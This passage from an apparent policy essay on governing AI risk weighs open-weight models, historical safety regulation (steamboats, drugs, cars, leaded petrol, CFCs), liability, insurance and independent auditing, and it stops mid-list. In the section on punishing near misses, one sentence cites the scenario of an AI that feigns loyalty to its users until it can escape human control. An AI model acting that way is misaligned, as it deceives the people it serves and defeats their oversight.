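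A large company's ability to pay for a disaster is an advantage only if courts and governments are willing to collect the money. A $200 billion judgment might bankrupt a company that owes money to many others, so officials might press for a smaller settlement to protect the financial system. Investors who expect such leniency will worry less about accidents. West (2026) told a US Senate committee that concentration and the race to build artificial general intelligence had led AI firms to take risks that fall on the wider economy and the public.

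### Are open-weight models a remedy?

Open-weight models let people use and study AI without a large company's permission. Mistral, a French developer of such models, told Axios that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. Konwinski argues that AI safety, like safety in medicine and aviation, depends on finding and correcting mistakes, and that more researchers would find more mistakes. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposes wide access to AI as the answer to the danger that its owners will neglect everyone else.

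A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. If the model turns out to give useful help with a biological weapon, the developer can correct the next version but not the existing copies. The Bank of England warns that open-weight models may soon run more cheaply than closed ones, which would make advanced AI more useful to criminals. Regulators can enforce a safety law against the original developer, but they can't supervise everyone who has a copy.

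Open models also spread power less than their supporters hope. Running a large model for millions of people takes a lot of computing power, and five companies own most of it. Training the next model costs billions, so the public depends on rich developers such as Meta and Alibaba to keep publishing their models, and they can stop whenever it no longer suits them.

Publishing weights is a better remedy for concentration when tests show a model to be fairly harmless than when it is near a danger threshold. Researchers could have access to the most dangerous models without being able to copy them. Konwinski, who does not want openness regardless of the consequences, proposes a publicly and philanthropically funded research centre with its own large supply of computing power. Independent scientists could study frontier models there and later advise regulators, though he expects the centre's budget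 to be smaller than those of the largest companies.

### Fewer racers or weaker companies?

Suppose a safety rule would prevent 60% of the expected harm from AI if there were three developers, but their political power reduced its chance of becoming law to 30%. With ten weaker developers, the rule would have a 50% chance of becoming law but would prevent only 30% of the harm, because they would race harder and be more difficult to supervise. On average, the rule would prevent 18% of the harm with three developers and 15% with ten. If the three developers could reduce its chance of passing to 20%, their average would fall to 12%, and having ten developers would be safer.

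The real numbers are unknown, but governments can improve the chances of imposing safeguards without adding competitors to the AI race. They could hire their own experts and find out how much a slowdown would cost. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a bill that would make financial firms disclose their exposure to AI companies' construction projects. An article from Vanderbilt Law School recommends separating the companies that make models from those that own data centres, and regulating both somewhat like utilities. Delaying one model would then put less of the economy at risk, though new independent model companies might also join the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can improve outcomes in some versions of their model of the race. It would add a competitor, but one that could go slowly, and its staff would know enough to question what the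 private companies say.

Breaking up the leading developers looks like a worse choice for now. It would quickly create more companies racing each other. The political benefit would be uncertain, since the US government has already shown that it can make a leading company withdraw its best models. That judgement would change if one developer gained a lasting lead, or if the government came to depend on a single supplier it could not replace.

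## When has safety regulation succeeded against industry opposition?

Governments have imposed safety rules on powerful industries many times. Among the best-known examples are the rules on steamboats, medicines, cars, leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Several of these industries defeated or outlasted one rule before a later one worked, so we can see what changed in between.

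### Steamboat boilers

Boiler explosions began killing people on American steamboats in 1816 and, by one historian's estimate, had killed about 3,270 by 1848. Opponents of regulation argued that owners would look after their boats out of self-interest and that the federal government had no right to interfere with private property. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a history of the steamboat laws, describes doubts about Congress's constitutional powers as the most serious obstacle, ahead of the owners' opposition.

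Nobody knew for certain why steamboat boilers exploded. After an explosion near Memphis killed about 60 people in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that the water turned into explosive hydrogen. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and few of the people who ran steamboats read it.

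In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, killing about 150 people, and Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in July. The law required two boiler inspections a year but did not tell inspectors what to check. Their only pay was $5 from the owner for each inspection, so they had a reason to be lenient. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because most owners had too little money to pay them. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) found that the 1838 law had no measurable effect on explosions or deaths.

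The second law, passed in August 1852, gave inspectors a definite test. Once a year they had to fill each boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure, which the law capped at 110 pounds per square inch. Engineers and pilots now needed licences, and every boat needed a safety valve in a locked case to keep the crew from tampering with it. A new federal service carried out the inspections, and owners no longer paid the inspectors.

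By then the owners disagreed among themselves. Those on the east coast still tended to oppose regulation, but western owners wanted the government to pay for inspections, and many wanted it to license engineers. They also persuaded Congress to drop the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence. Another disaster, the wreck of a racing steamboat on the Hudson that killed at least 70 people, helped the bill pass 33 days later.

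Steamboat boiler explosions on the western rivers killed an average of 96 people per billion person-miles of travel in the eight years up to 1852 and 28 in the next eight, according to data collected by Langlois and colleagues. Congress did not pass an effective law until 1852, 36 years after the first deadly explosion.

Those figures end in 1860, so they omit the worst accident. In 1865 the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi with a badly patched boiler and more than 2,400 people aboard, far more than it could safely carry. Over 1,700 died. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* blames corruption and local officials who did not enforce the 1852 law. In 1871 Congress put inspection under a central authority and let inspectors limit the number of passengers.

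### Medicines

From 1938 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could keep a new drug off the market if it thought the drug unsafe, but companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked. In 1961 Senator Estes Kefauver introduced a bill to require this proof and lower drug prices. Manufacturers, many medical researchers and the American Medical Association opposed it. The association argued that doctors could judge for themselves whether a drug worked.

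In September 1960, an American company asked the FDA for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative that had been on sale in West Germany since 1957 and that many women took for morning sickness. According to Global Health NOW, FDA official Frances Oldham Kelsey distrusted the company's safety data and kept asking for more, until doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects and the company withdrew its application. Thalidomide caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. About 20,000 Americans had taken it without approval because the company had given it to doctors for an unregulated trial.

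The scandal broke the opposition within months, and Congress passed a version of Kefauver's bill in October 1962, though he had to give up his main measures on prices. Thalidomide was not a good argument for the rest of the bill, since Kelsey had stopped the drug under the old law for safety reasons, not effectiveness. But the scandal made the FDA popular and the industry's assurances hard to believe.

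Under the 1962 law, a company had to show in controlled trials that a drug worked, and then wait for the FDA to approve it. Before 1962, an application took effect automatically after a fixed period unless the FDA objected. The new law also required companies to report side effects and accept regular factory inspections.

The law made the FDA review the effectiveness of drugs it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 it had reviewed 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them, nearly a third, ineffective. Patients had wasted money on these drugs and perhaps missed better treatment. The law came only five years after thalidomide's launch, but companies had been selling ineffective medicines for much longer.

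### Cars

By the mid-1960s, car crashes were killing nearly 50,000 Americans a year. Carmakers blamed bad drivers and bad roads, and said that customers would not pay for safety. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of ignoring designs that would protect people in a crash. General Motors hired detectives to investigate Nader's private life. When this came out, the company's president had to apologise to a Senate subcommittee, and Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 by overwhelming majorities.

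The act let a new agency, now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), set standards for every new car. Manufacturers certify that their cars comply, and the agency can test the cars and order recalls. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists the main early requirements as seat belts, steering columns that absorb energy, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels.

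Most Americans didn't wear seat belts until states required them to. New York passed the first such law in 1984. In an official evaluation, *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Kahane (2015) found only one abrupt improvement in the safety of vehicles on the road in more than fifty years. It came between 1984 and 1988, when millions of people began to use the belts already in their cars.

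The United States took about two decades to require airbags. In 1971 Ford's leaders privately asked President Nixon to hold back a rule that would have required automatic protection in a crash, and his secret taping system recorded the meeting. Regulators delayed the rule repeatedly and scrapped it in 1981. Insurers, who pay for injuries, sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that the agency had not justified its decision. The government then offered to drop the requirement if states with two thirds of the population passed seat belt laws. To avoid the requirement, carmakers spent heavily on a campaign that helped pass those laws. Congress required airbags in 1991.

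Early airbags inflated so forcefully that they killed nearly 300 people, many of them children, in low-speed crashes. Manufacturers began to install gentler ones in the 1998 model year, after regulators changed the test that airbags had to pass.

Between 1960 and 2012, deaths of car and light-truck occupants per mile travelled fell by 81%. Kahane estimates that safer vehicles, including greater use of seat belts, cut the risk by 56%, and that other factors, including better roads, less drunk driving, better emergency medicine and an older population of drivers, cut it by 57%. Together, these reductions left 19% of the original risk (44% of 43%). Safer vehicles saved an estimated 613,501 lives over the period, of which seat belts account for 329,715, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015).

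A later official study, *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), covers 1968 to 2019. It estimates that safety equipment cost just over $1 trillion, including the extra fuel needed to carry its weight, and produced benefits worth $17.3 trillion. Most of that is the value placed on life and health, but the other benefits alone come to $3.7 trillion. By the time the law passed, cars had been killing more than 10,000 Americans a year for nearly half a century, since about 1918.

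### Leaded petrol

In 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a lead compound prevented engine knock, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the compound. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant became delirious and died of lead poisoning. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol, and Ethyl suspended sales while the US Surgeon General investigated.

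At a government conference in 1925, one industry representative called the lead additive in petrol an "apparent gift of God". Others argued that the deaths showed a danger only to workers, which careful handling could prevent. The Surgeon General's committee tested 252 people over a few months, found no good reason for a ban, and asked the government to keep studying the additive, but the government did not. The industry paid for most research on lead in petrol over the next four decades, and its leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, maintained that the amounts people absorbed were natural and harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, whose funding came from outside the industry, estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural level of lead.

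Carmakers stopped supporting leaded petrol because of rules on other pollutants. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required them to cut smog-forming exhaust gases by about 90%, and they chose to do so with catalytic converters, which lead destroys. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl, which made the lead additive, in 1962 and now needed unleaded petrol. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required large filling stations to sell it from 1974, and in 1973 it ordered refiners to reduce the lead in their other petrol in stages. Ethyl sued, but in 1976 an appeals court upheld the order by a single vote, ruling that the agency could act on a serious risk without waiting for proof of harm.

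A government health survey found that Americans' average blood lead fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, as refiners cut the lead they added to gasoline by about half. The Reagan administration had been considering relaxing the limits on lead in gasoline, but these results helped to persuade the EPA to tighten them. In 1985 it ordered the limit cut from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1 within a year. Average blood lead fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990, although food manufacturers had also stopped using lead solder in cans.

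Lead producers had predicted that the phase-down would waste crude oil and ruin the engines of older cars. The EPA expected the 1985 limit to cost refiners $608 million in 1986, or roughly half a cent per gallon of petrol sold. It also expected drivers to save $914 million on maintenance, because lead corrodes spark plugs and exhaust pipes. Both figures were forecasts, but trading between refiners provides some evidence that the cost was low. Refiners could buy and sell the right to use lead for only a few cents a gram. If removing lead had been as expensive as producers said, refiners would have paid more for that right.

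Almost fifty years passed between the workers' deaths and the first federal limits. Lead damages children's brains permanently, so the later rules could not undo the harm done during the delay.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) worked well in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and they weren't flammable or toxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, called this an unproven hypothesis but promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they endangered health.

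The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. American consumers had already begun to avoid them, and other propellants were cheap. Producers then formed a lobby group against further rules, and around 1981 DuPont largely stopped looking for substitutes, since customers had no reason to buy a more expensive chemical while CFCs remained legal. Other uses of CFCs grew, and world production began to rise again.

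In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. In September 1986, before anyone had proved that CFCs were responsible, DuPont came out in favour of international limits on them. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it was well placed to sell the substitutes. It also feared that Congress would restrict only American producers and leave the market to European rivals, who still opposed strict limits. Historians disagree about which reason mattered most, but apart from the lost sales, an international rule served DuPont's interests.

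The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century and gave poorer countries more time. Members also agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which removed much of the advantage of not joining. In March 1988, after a scientific panel convened by NASA confirmed that ozone was declining and linked the decline to CFCs, DuPont said it would stop making them. Later agreements required rich countries to phase out CFCs completely by 1996 and created a fund to help poorer ones.

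The industry had warned that $135 billion of American equipment depended on CFCs. The actual costs were lower than officials had expected. In 1988 the EPA estimated that a 50% cut in CFCs would cost $3.55 per kilogram. By 1993 it estimated that eliminating them entirely would cost $2.45. Companies had expected some substitutes to take eight or nine years to find, but found them in two.

Countries have eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances covered by the Montreal Protocol. The treaty's scientific advisers expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 in most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. The treaty came 13 years after the first warning, which is quick for a danger nobody could see, but CFCs stay in the air for decades, and those already released will keep damaging the ozone layer.

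### Do people take back the safety gains?

In the most famous attack on car safety rules, *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the rules had not reduced highway deaths. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the required devices. Peltzman's explanation was that people drive less carefully when they feel safer, so more occupants survived but there were more accidents and more pedestrians died.

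Most economists accept that some drivers respond like this, but most later studies find the response much too small to cancel the benefit. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving but concluded that the engineering gains far outweighed it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with better data and found little or no such response.

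Seat belt laws provide a better test, because states adopted them in different years and researchers can compare states with and without them. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found no significant sign of riskier driving, but also that belts saved considerably fewer lives than NHTSA believed. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) added 22 years of data and found that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5% to 9%. Pedestrian and cyclist deaths did not rise in the main results, but they did in a few alternative versions of the analysis, so whether the laws lead to riskier driving is not completely settled.

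*An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (2006) comes closer to Peltzman's view. Mannering, Maheshri and Winston looked at individual drivers and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They suggest that drivers used the extra safety to make faster trips. This explanation is more plausible for antilock brakes, which drivers can feel working, than for airbags or collapsible steering columns, which protect drivers only in a crash.

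In Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman later called the original seat belt research "a primitive piece of work" but stood by the theory. The official estimates also have a weakness. Kahane's method estimates how many more people would have died without the devices in the fatal crashes that happened, so it would miss any extra crashes that bolder driving caused. The true number of lives saved is probably somewhat below the official one, but well above zero.

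The objection hardly applies to lead or CFCs. People did not start breathing more exhaust because petrol had become less poisonous.

### Would the industries have improved anyway?

This objection is stronger, at least for steamboats and cars. Explosions per person-mile on the western rivers fell by more than 90% between 1825 and 1851, before any effective law. Mechanics had developed better gauges and a separate pump that kept water flowing into the boiler while the boat was docked, when most explosions happened. Langlois and colleagues projected this trend forward to estimate what would have happened without the 1852 law. Actual explosions were 77% below the projection in 1853 but only 42% below it by 1860. The law seems to have brought forward much of the safety that the industry would have reached later, which still saved many passengers.

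For cars, the same paper gives deaths per vehicle mile back to the 1920s. They fell by about 3.4% a year between the mid-1920s and 1957, by less than 1% a year in the next decade, and by about 3.6% a year from 1967 to 1987. This could mean that the 1966 act restarted progress after a bad decade, or that the long-run trend resumed on its own.

Kahane's figures suggest that the sceptic is right about the early years. In 1975 the average vehicle on the road was less than 10% safer than in 1955, because many old cars were still in use. Most of the improvement since 1965 had come from other causes, including new motorways and a large generation of teenage drivers growing up. Between 1983 and 2012, by contrast, the risk due to vehicles roughly halved, while the risk due to everything else fell by only about a sixth.

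Official publicity also gives the rules too much credit. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* attributes more than 860,000 prevented deaths to the agency's standards. In the yearly figures from the study by Simons and colleagues, which NHTSA published at the same time, the standards account for about 552,000 of these, and equipment that manufacturers installed voluntarily accounts for about 309,000. Regulation may have prompted some of the voluntary installation, since a company that expects a rule has a reason to comply early. But NHTSA should have disclosed that its total includes voluntary equipment, which accounts for more than a third of the prevented deaths.

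Road safety also depends on more than car design. Between 1979 and 2002, road deaths fell by 16% in the United States but by 46% in Britain and about 50% in Canada and Australia, according to Science Serving Society. Those countries regulated car design too, so most of the difference probably came from other factors, such as traffic law and how people drove.

Boat owners and carmakers had some commercial reason to improve, because accidents hurt their own customers. Leaded petrol and CFCs mostly harmed other people, and companies made no comparable improvement in either before governments acted. Refiners used more and more lead until about 1970, and CFC production was growing again in the 1980s. Regulation therefore deserves the most credit where companies had the least commercial reason to change.

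### A list of winners

These five cases were chosen because regulation succeeded, so they show that industries can lose, but not how often they do. Tobacco companies held off serious regulation for half a century, and the certification system that made flying safe still approved the flawed Boeing 737 MAX. The fairest test would take every safety rule proposed in a given year, such as 1960, and count how many became law and worked.

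The failures within the five cases are more useful than the successes. Steamboat owners had much the same interests in 1838 as in 1852, lead was as poisonous in 1925 as in 1973, and DuPont had the same product to defend in 1981 as in 1986. Since the industry stayed roughly the same in each case, its power alone cannot explain why it won the first time and lost the second. But public attitudes to government and other things changed between the dates, so this evidence is only suggestive.

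Many of the governments behind the Montreal Protocol tried the same approach to climate change, but world carbon dioxide emissions kept rising for decades. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy and had no cheap replacement at the time, whereas CFCs were a small part of a few large companies' business.

A government can also overcome industry opposition and pass a bad regulation. A British law of 1865 required someone to walk in front of every self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag, and *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* cites such laws as an example of regulation that did unintended harm. The 1962 drug law also had harmful effects. An earlier study by Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching American patients each year fell by more than half after it passed, and concluded that patients lost more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding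 useless ones. The decline had begun before the law, and new drugs became rarer in Britain too, so the law was probably only part of the cause. Still, regulators have a reason to worry less about patients who die because a good drug arrives late, since those deaths do not make headlines as thalidomide did.

### Conditions that recur

Six conditions helped these rules to succeed, although no case met all of them fully.

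| Condition | Steamboats | Medicines | Cars | Leaded petrol | Ozone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm with a clear cause | Visible, but cause disputed | Yes, mostly abroad | Visible, but blamed on drivers | Only among workers, until blood surveys | Only with instruments |
| Measurable standard | From 1852 | Controlled trials | Equipment and crash tests | Grams per gallon | Tonnes made and used |
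| Affordable fix or substitute | Yes | Trials were expensive | Cheap belts, dearer airbags | Yes | Yes, once companies looked |
| Split within the industry | Western against eastern owners | Little | Little, though insurers wanted airbags | Carmakers against lead producers | DuPont against European producers |
| Regulator with its own information | Weak until 1852 | Partly, as companies ran the trials | Crash records and tests | Not until the 1970s | Yes |
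| Time to correct errors | Yes | Not for the affected children | Yes | Not for exposed children | Barely |
| Years from known harm to a rule that worked | 36 | 5, counting from thalidomide | About 50 | 49 | 13 |

A measurable standard is the only condition that every successful rule fully met. The 1838 inspectors had to judge whether a boiler was safe, and owners could always find an inspector who thought it was. After 1852, inspectors tested whether the boiler held the required pressure. Such a standard also protects honest companies from arbitrary officials, which may be why the western owners accepted it. Someone still has to apply the standard, as the *Sultana* disaster showed.

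Safety regulation has succeeded against harms that people could measure but not see. Blood tests provided evidence of harm from lead, and ozone instruments provided it for CFCs, as wreckage had for steamboats. But someone has to fund the measurements before anyone knows there is a problem. British scientists had been recording ozone in Antarctica since the 1950s, long before Molina and Rowland gave them a reason to worry about it. In 1926, nobody independent of the industry was measuring lead in the American public on that scale, and the industry's account went largely unchallenged for forty years.

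An affordable fix matters partly because it weakens industry's best argument, but it does not have to be on sale when the debate begins. DuPont lost interest in CFC substitutes when regulation looked unlikely and resumed work on them when it looked likely, so the lack of an alternative in the early 1980s was partly due to the lack of a rule. Regulators cannot always count on this. Some problems have no cheap solution, and a law that assumes one will either fail or force the product off the market.

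The medicines case shows that a rule can pass without a split in the industry, but it took an international scandal, and Kefauver still had to give up his price measures. In the lead and ozone cases, a large company changed sides because it stood to gain from the rule or to lose less than a rival, and its support probably mattered more than scientific reports. The Clean Air Act accidentally created such a split by giving carmakers a reason to want lead out of petrol.

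The FDA ran no drug trials of its own, but it could keep a drug off the market until the company produced convincing evidence. This power was a good substitute for independent information, because silence and delay hurt the company instead of the public. Lead producers, by contrast, had been able to sell their product for as long as the evidence remained unclear.

Nearly all these rules were wrong or incomplete at first. Congress needed three steamboat laws, and regulators had to change the airbag standard after airbags built to meet it had killed children. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with chemicals that spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase those down too. Two years later, scientists monitoring the air discovered that somebody was making a banned CFC again. They traced much of it to eastern China, and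 emissions fell soon afterwards. Each correction took years, and the harm in the meantime was serious but never great enough to prevent the next attempt.

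## Which institutions have made safety pay?

Governments made medicines and cars safer mostly by telling companies what to do. Other institutions let companies decide but change what those companies gain or lose by being careful. Courts can make them pay for the harm they cause, insurers can charge them more for taking risks, auditors can expose them to penalties, and rivals can punish them for damaging the industry's reputation. Each of these has worked in some industry and failed in another.

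### Liability

Liability makes a company pay for more of the harm it causes, so more of the precautions it could take will save it money. No official has to decide in advance which precautions are worthwhile.

Some of the best evidence that liability improves safety comes from American roads. Starting in the 1970s, several states adopted "no-fault" insurance laws, which limit drivers' right to sue each other. The economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia compared states between 1970 and 1998 and found that these laws increased traffic deaths. The threat of a lawsuit apparently made people drive more carefully, even though careless driving already put their own lives at risk.

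AI developers are harder to sue than drivers. Under ordinary American law, a victim must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil explains in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that this means naming a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and that deciding not to build the system does not count as one. Weil recommends strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it was careful. Courts already apply it to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, and could extend it to AI systems that their developers cannot predict or control.

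Strict liability still requires proof that the system caused the harm. This is easier for AI than for climate change, because a victim can often trace the damage to one company's model. But Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that lawsuits cannot deal with long causal chains. If a developer publishes research that helps its rivals catch up, and the leaders then cut back on safety to stay ahead, a court is unlikely to hold the first developer responsible for the eventual accident.

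Companies also pay damages long after the decisions that led to them. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a payment due in ten years counts 39% as much in today's decision as one due now. The executives who made the decision may have left by then.

The most serious limit is that a company can't pay more than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that a company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause takes too little care, enters dangerous businesses it should stay out of, and has little reason to insure itself. Suppose a company with $2 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 billion accident. Full insurance would cost at least $200 million a year. Without insurance, the company expects to lose only $20 million a year, so most of the premium would go toward protecting other people.

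### Punishing near misses

Weil proposes making companies pay for a possible catastrophe before it happens. When an AI system causes an accident related to a much larger danger, the court would add punitive damages to reflect that danger.

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster that does $1 trillion of harm, far more than its developer could pay. That risk amounts to an average of $1 billion in harm. The model also has a 10% chance of causing a similar but much smaller accident. If the court adds $10 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, the developer will pay an average of $1 billion extra, which matches the average harm from the disaster. This gives the developer the right incentive even though it couldn't pay for the disaster itself.

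This works only if near misses are much more common than disasters. If the smaller accident had a 1% chance of happening, the court would have to add $100 billion, which few developers could pay. Some dangers may produce no near misses. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes an AI that pretends to serve its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control. Weil concedes that his proposal would do little about that kind of risk.

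Companies might also learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the chance of a large one. Weil would therefore make the punitive damages depend on how much the precautions that prevent small accidents would also reduce the chance of a large one. That is sensible in theory, but a jury would have to choose between paid experts who disagreed about the probability of an event that had never happened.

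Current law is also an obstacle, because punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and American courts have no precedent for calculating them from harm that did not occur. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route. But legislation could still conflict with a 2003 Supreme Court ruling that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages. If the smaller accident in the example did $50 million of harm, the developer would owe 200 times that amount in punitive damages.

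Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues for relying mainly on liability because it directly addresses the central problem that AI developers put other people at risk. Other scholars would use liability mainly to fill gaps until regulators write proper rules. Weil's case is strong for accidents large enough to matter to a company but small enough for it to pay for. For larger accidents, liability depends on near misses. It also works poorly against governments and against foreign developers with few assets in the victim's country.

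### What technology companies have paid for

Technology companies have paid some very large settlements, but the largest ones concern data.

| Company and year | Amount | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2019 | $5 billion | Breaking an earlier privacy order from US regulators |
| Meta, 2024 | $1.4 billion | Collecting Texans' facial data without consent |
| Google, 2025 | $1.375 billion | Tracking Texans' locations and private browsing, and collecting biometric data |
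| Anthropic, 2025 | $1.5 billion | Downloading pirated books |

None of these payments compensated anyone for an accident that an AI model caused. Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The judge had already ruled that training a model on books was lawful, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The settlement does not cover what Anthropic's models write.

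Liability was powerful in the Texas and book cases because the law set a price for each violation. American copyright law allows damages of at least $750 per infringed work, and the Texas biometric law allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, so nobody had to prove how much each author or Facebook user had been harmed. The companies' own records helped to establish the number of violations. The law usually sets no fixed price for an AI accident, and the cause may be disputed. Character.AI's settlements with bereaved families involve harms closer to those that safeguards are meant to prevent, but the terms are secret, so other developers cannot tell what a similar case might cost them.

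A payment also matters less as a company grows. The $1.5 billion equaled nearly four months of Anthropic's revenue when the company agreed to pay it, but about eight days of revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

### When insurers reduce risk

Insurance can make people less careful because somebody else pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. But insurers also have reasons to inspect customers, charge risky ones more and refuse to cover the worst. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although it did not fund the research.

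Private insurance gave petrol station owners in Michigan a financial reason to replace bad underground fuel tanks. Many American states have public funds that pay to clean up leaks from these tanks. The funds generally charge owners the same fee whatever the condition of the tank, so they spread the cost of leaks without rewarding owners who replace bad tanks. When Michigan closed its fund to new claims in the 1990s, owners had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for old or badly equipped tanks. The economists Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found that the change reduced leaks by more than 20%.

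Private insurers can save money by helping their customers avoid lawsuits without reducing harm. Trout cites research that found cyber insurers hired lawyers who hid damaging information after a breach, and employment insurers coached employers on avoiding lawsuits rather than on treating workers better. Strict liability makes this strategy less rewarding because a company cannot escape payment by appearing careful.

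Competition between insurers can also weaken their efforts to prevent losses. An insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a cheaper rival, which then benefits from the lower risk without having paid for it. An insurer without competitors keeps more of the benefit, and Trout cites evidence that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses. Specialised insurers also tend to do better because they know their industry well. Mutuals, which their customers own, tend to do better too, partly because the customers press each other to be careful.

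### Would insurance change a rich AI company?

The usual argument for compulsory insurance is that companies cannot pay for the harm they might cause. Trout concluded that this was not the main problem in AI, despite expecting it to be. Trout considered a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers could cover for one company. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each easily pay that. In mid-2025 Trout was unsure whether OpenAI and Anthropic could, but Anthropic has since accumulated several times that amount in cash.

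The $20 billion is based on what insurers can afford, not on how much damage AI might do, so the finding is less reassuring than it sounds. The leading developers could pay for any accident that insurers would cover, but not for the worst accidents.

Trout therefore makes two other arguments for insurance. Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident, and a premium makes them pay every year for the risk of a disaster they might prefer not to think about. An insurer that covered all the leading developers could also fund safety research that no single developer would pay for, since its rivals would benefit too.

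Existing insurance policies probably cover most small AI errors, such as a chatbot that invents a refund policy. They generally exclude nuclear harm, warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure. Trout proposes requiring the few most advanced developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, with no such exclusions. Developers could not buy this cover from an insurer they own, as Google and Microsoft might otherwise do, because they would only be paying themselves.

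Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the maximum payout for a few hundred million dollars of coverage. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, which is little more than one day of Anthropic's revenue. A premium of that size could still affect some decisions. A $50 million safeguard that halved it would save $100 million a year, even if the company's executives did not believe an accident would ever happen.

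An insurer would need to know that a safeguard worked before lowering a developer's premium for using it. Trout accepts that insurers may be able to judge only crude features, such as a developer's size and the industries it serves. Premiums based on those features would discourage growth without rewarding care. Insurers could instead require particular precautions, as cyber insurers do when they make customers use two-factor authentication.

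Insurers might also refuse to sell the policies. Trout expects very few to offer more than $500 million of cover, and proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, or else force insurers to share the risk. Insurers have a fairly good record on rare dangers they anticipated, such as nuclear accidents, but their models did not include the attacks of September 2001 or the long closures of the COVID-19 pandemic. They could also fail to anticipate harms from AI.

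### Auditors in Gujarat

Insurers and regulators need accurate information, but companies usually choose and pay the people who inspect them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the inspectors.

The Indian state of Gujarat required its dirtier factories to hire an auditor to measure their pollution three times a year. The factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical factory cost around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Auditors reported that about 85% of readings met the legal limit, but independent checks at the same factories found that only 56% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

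The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change four things:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
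4. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

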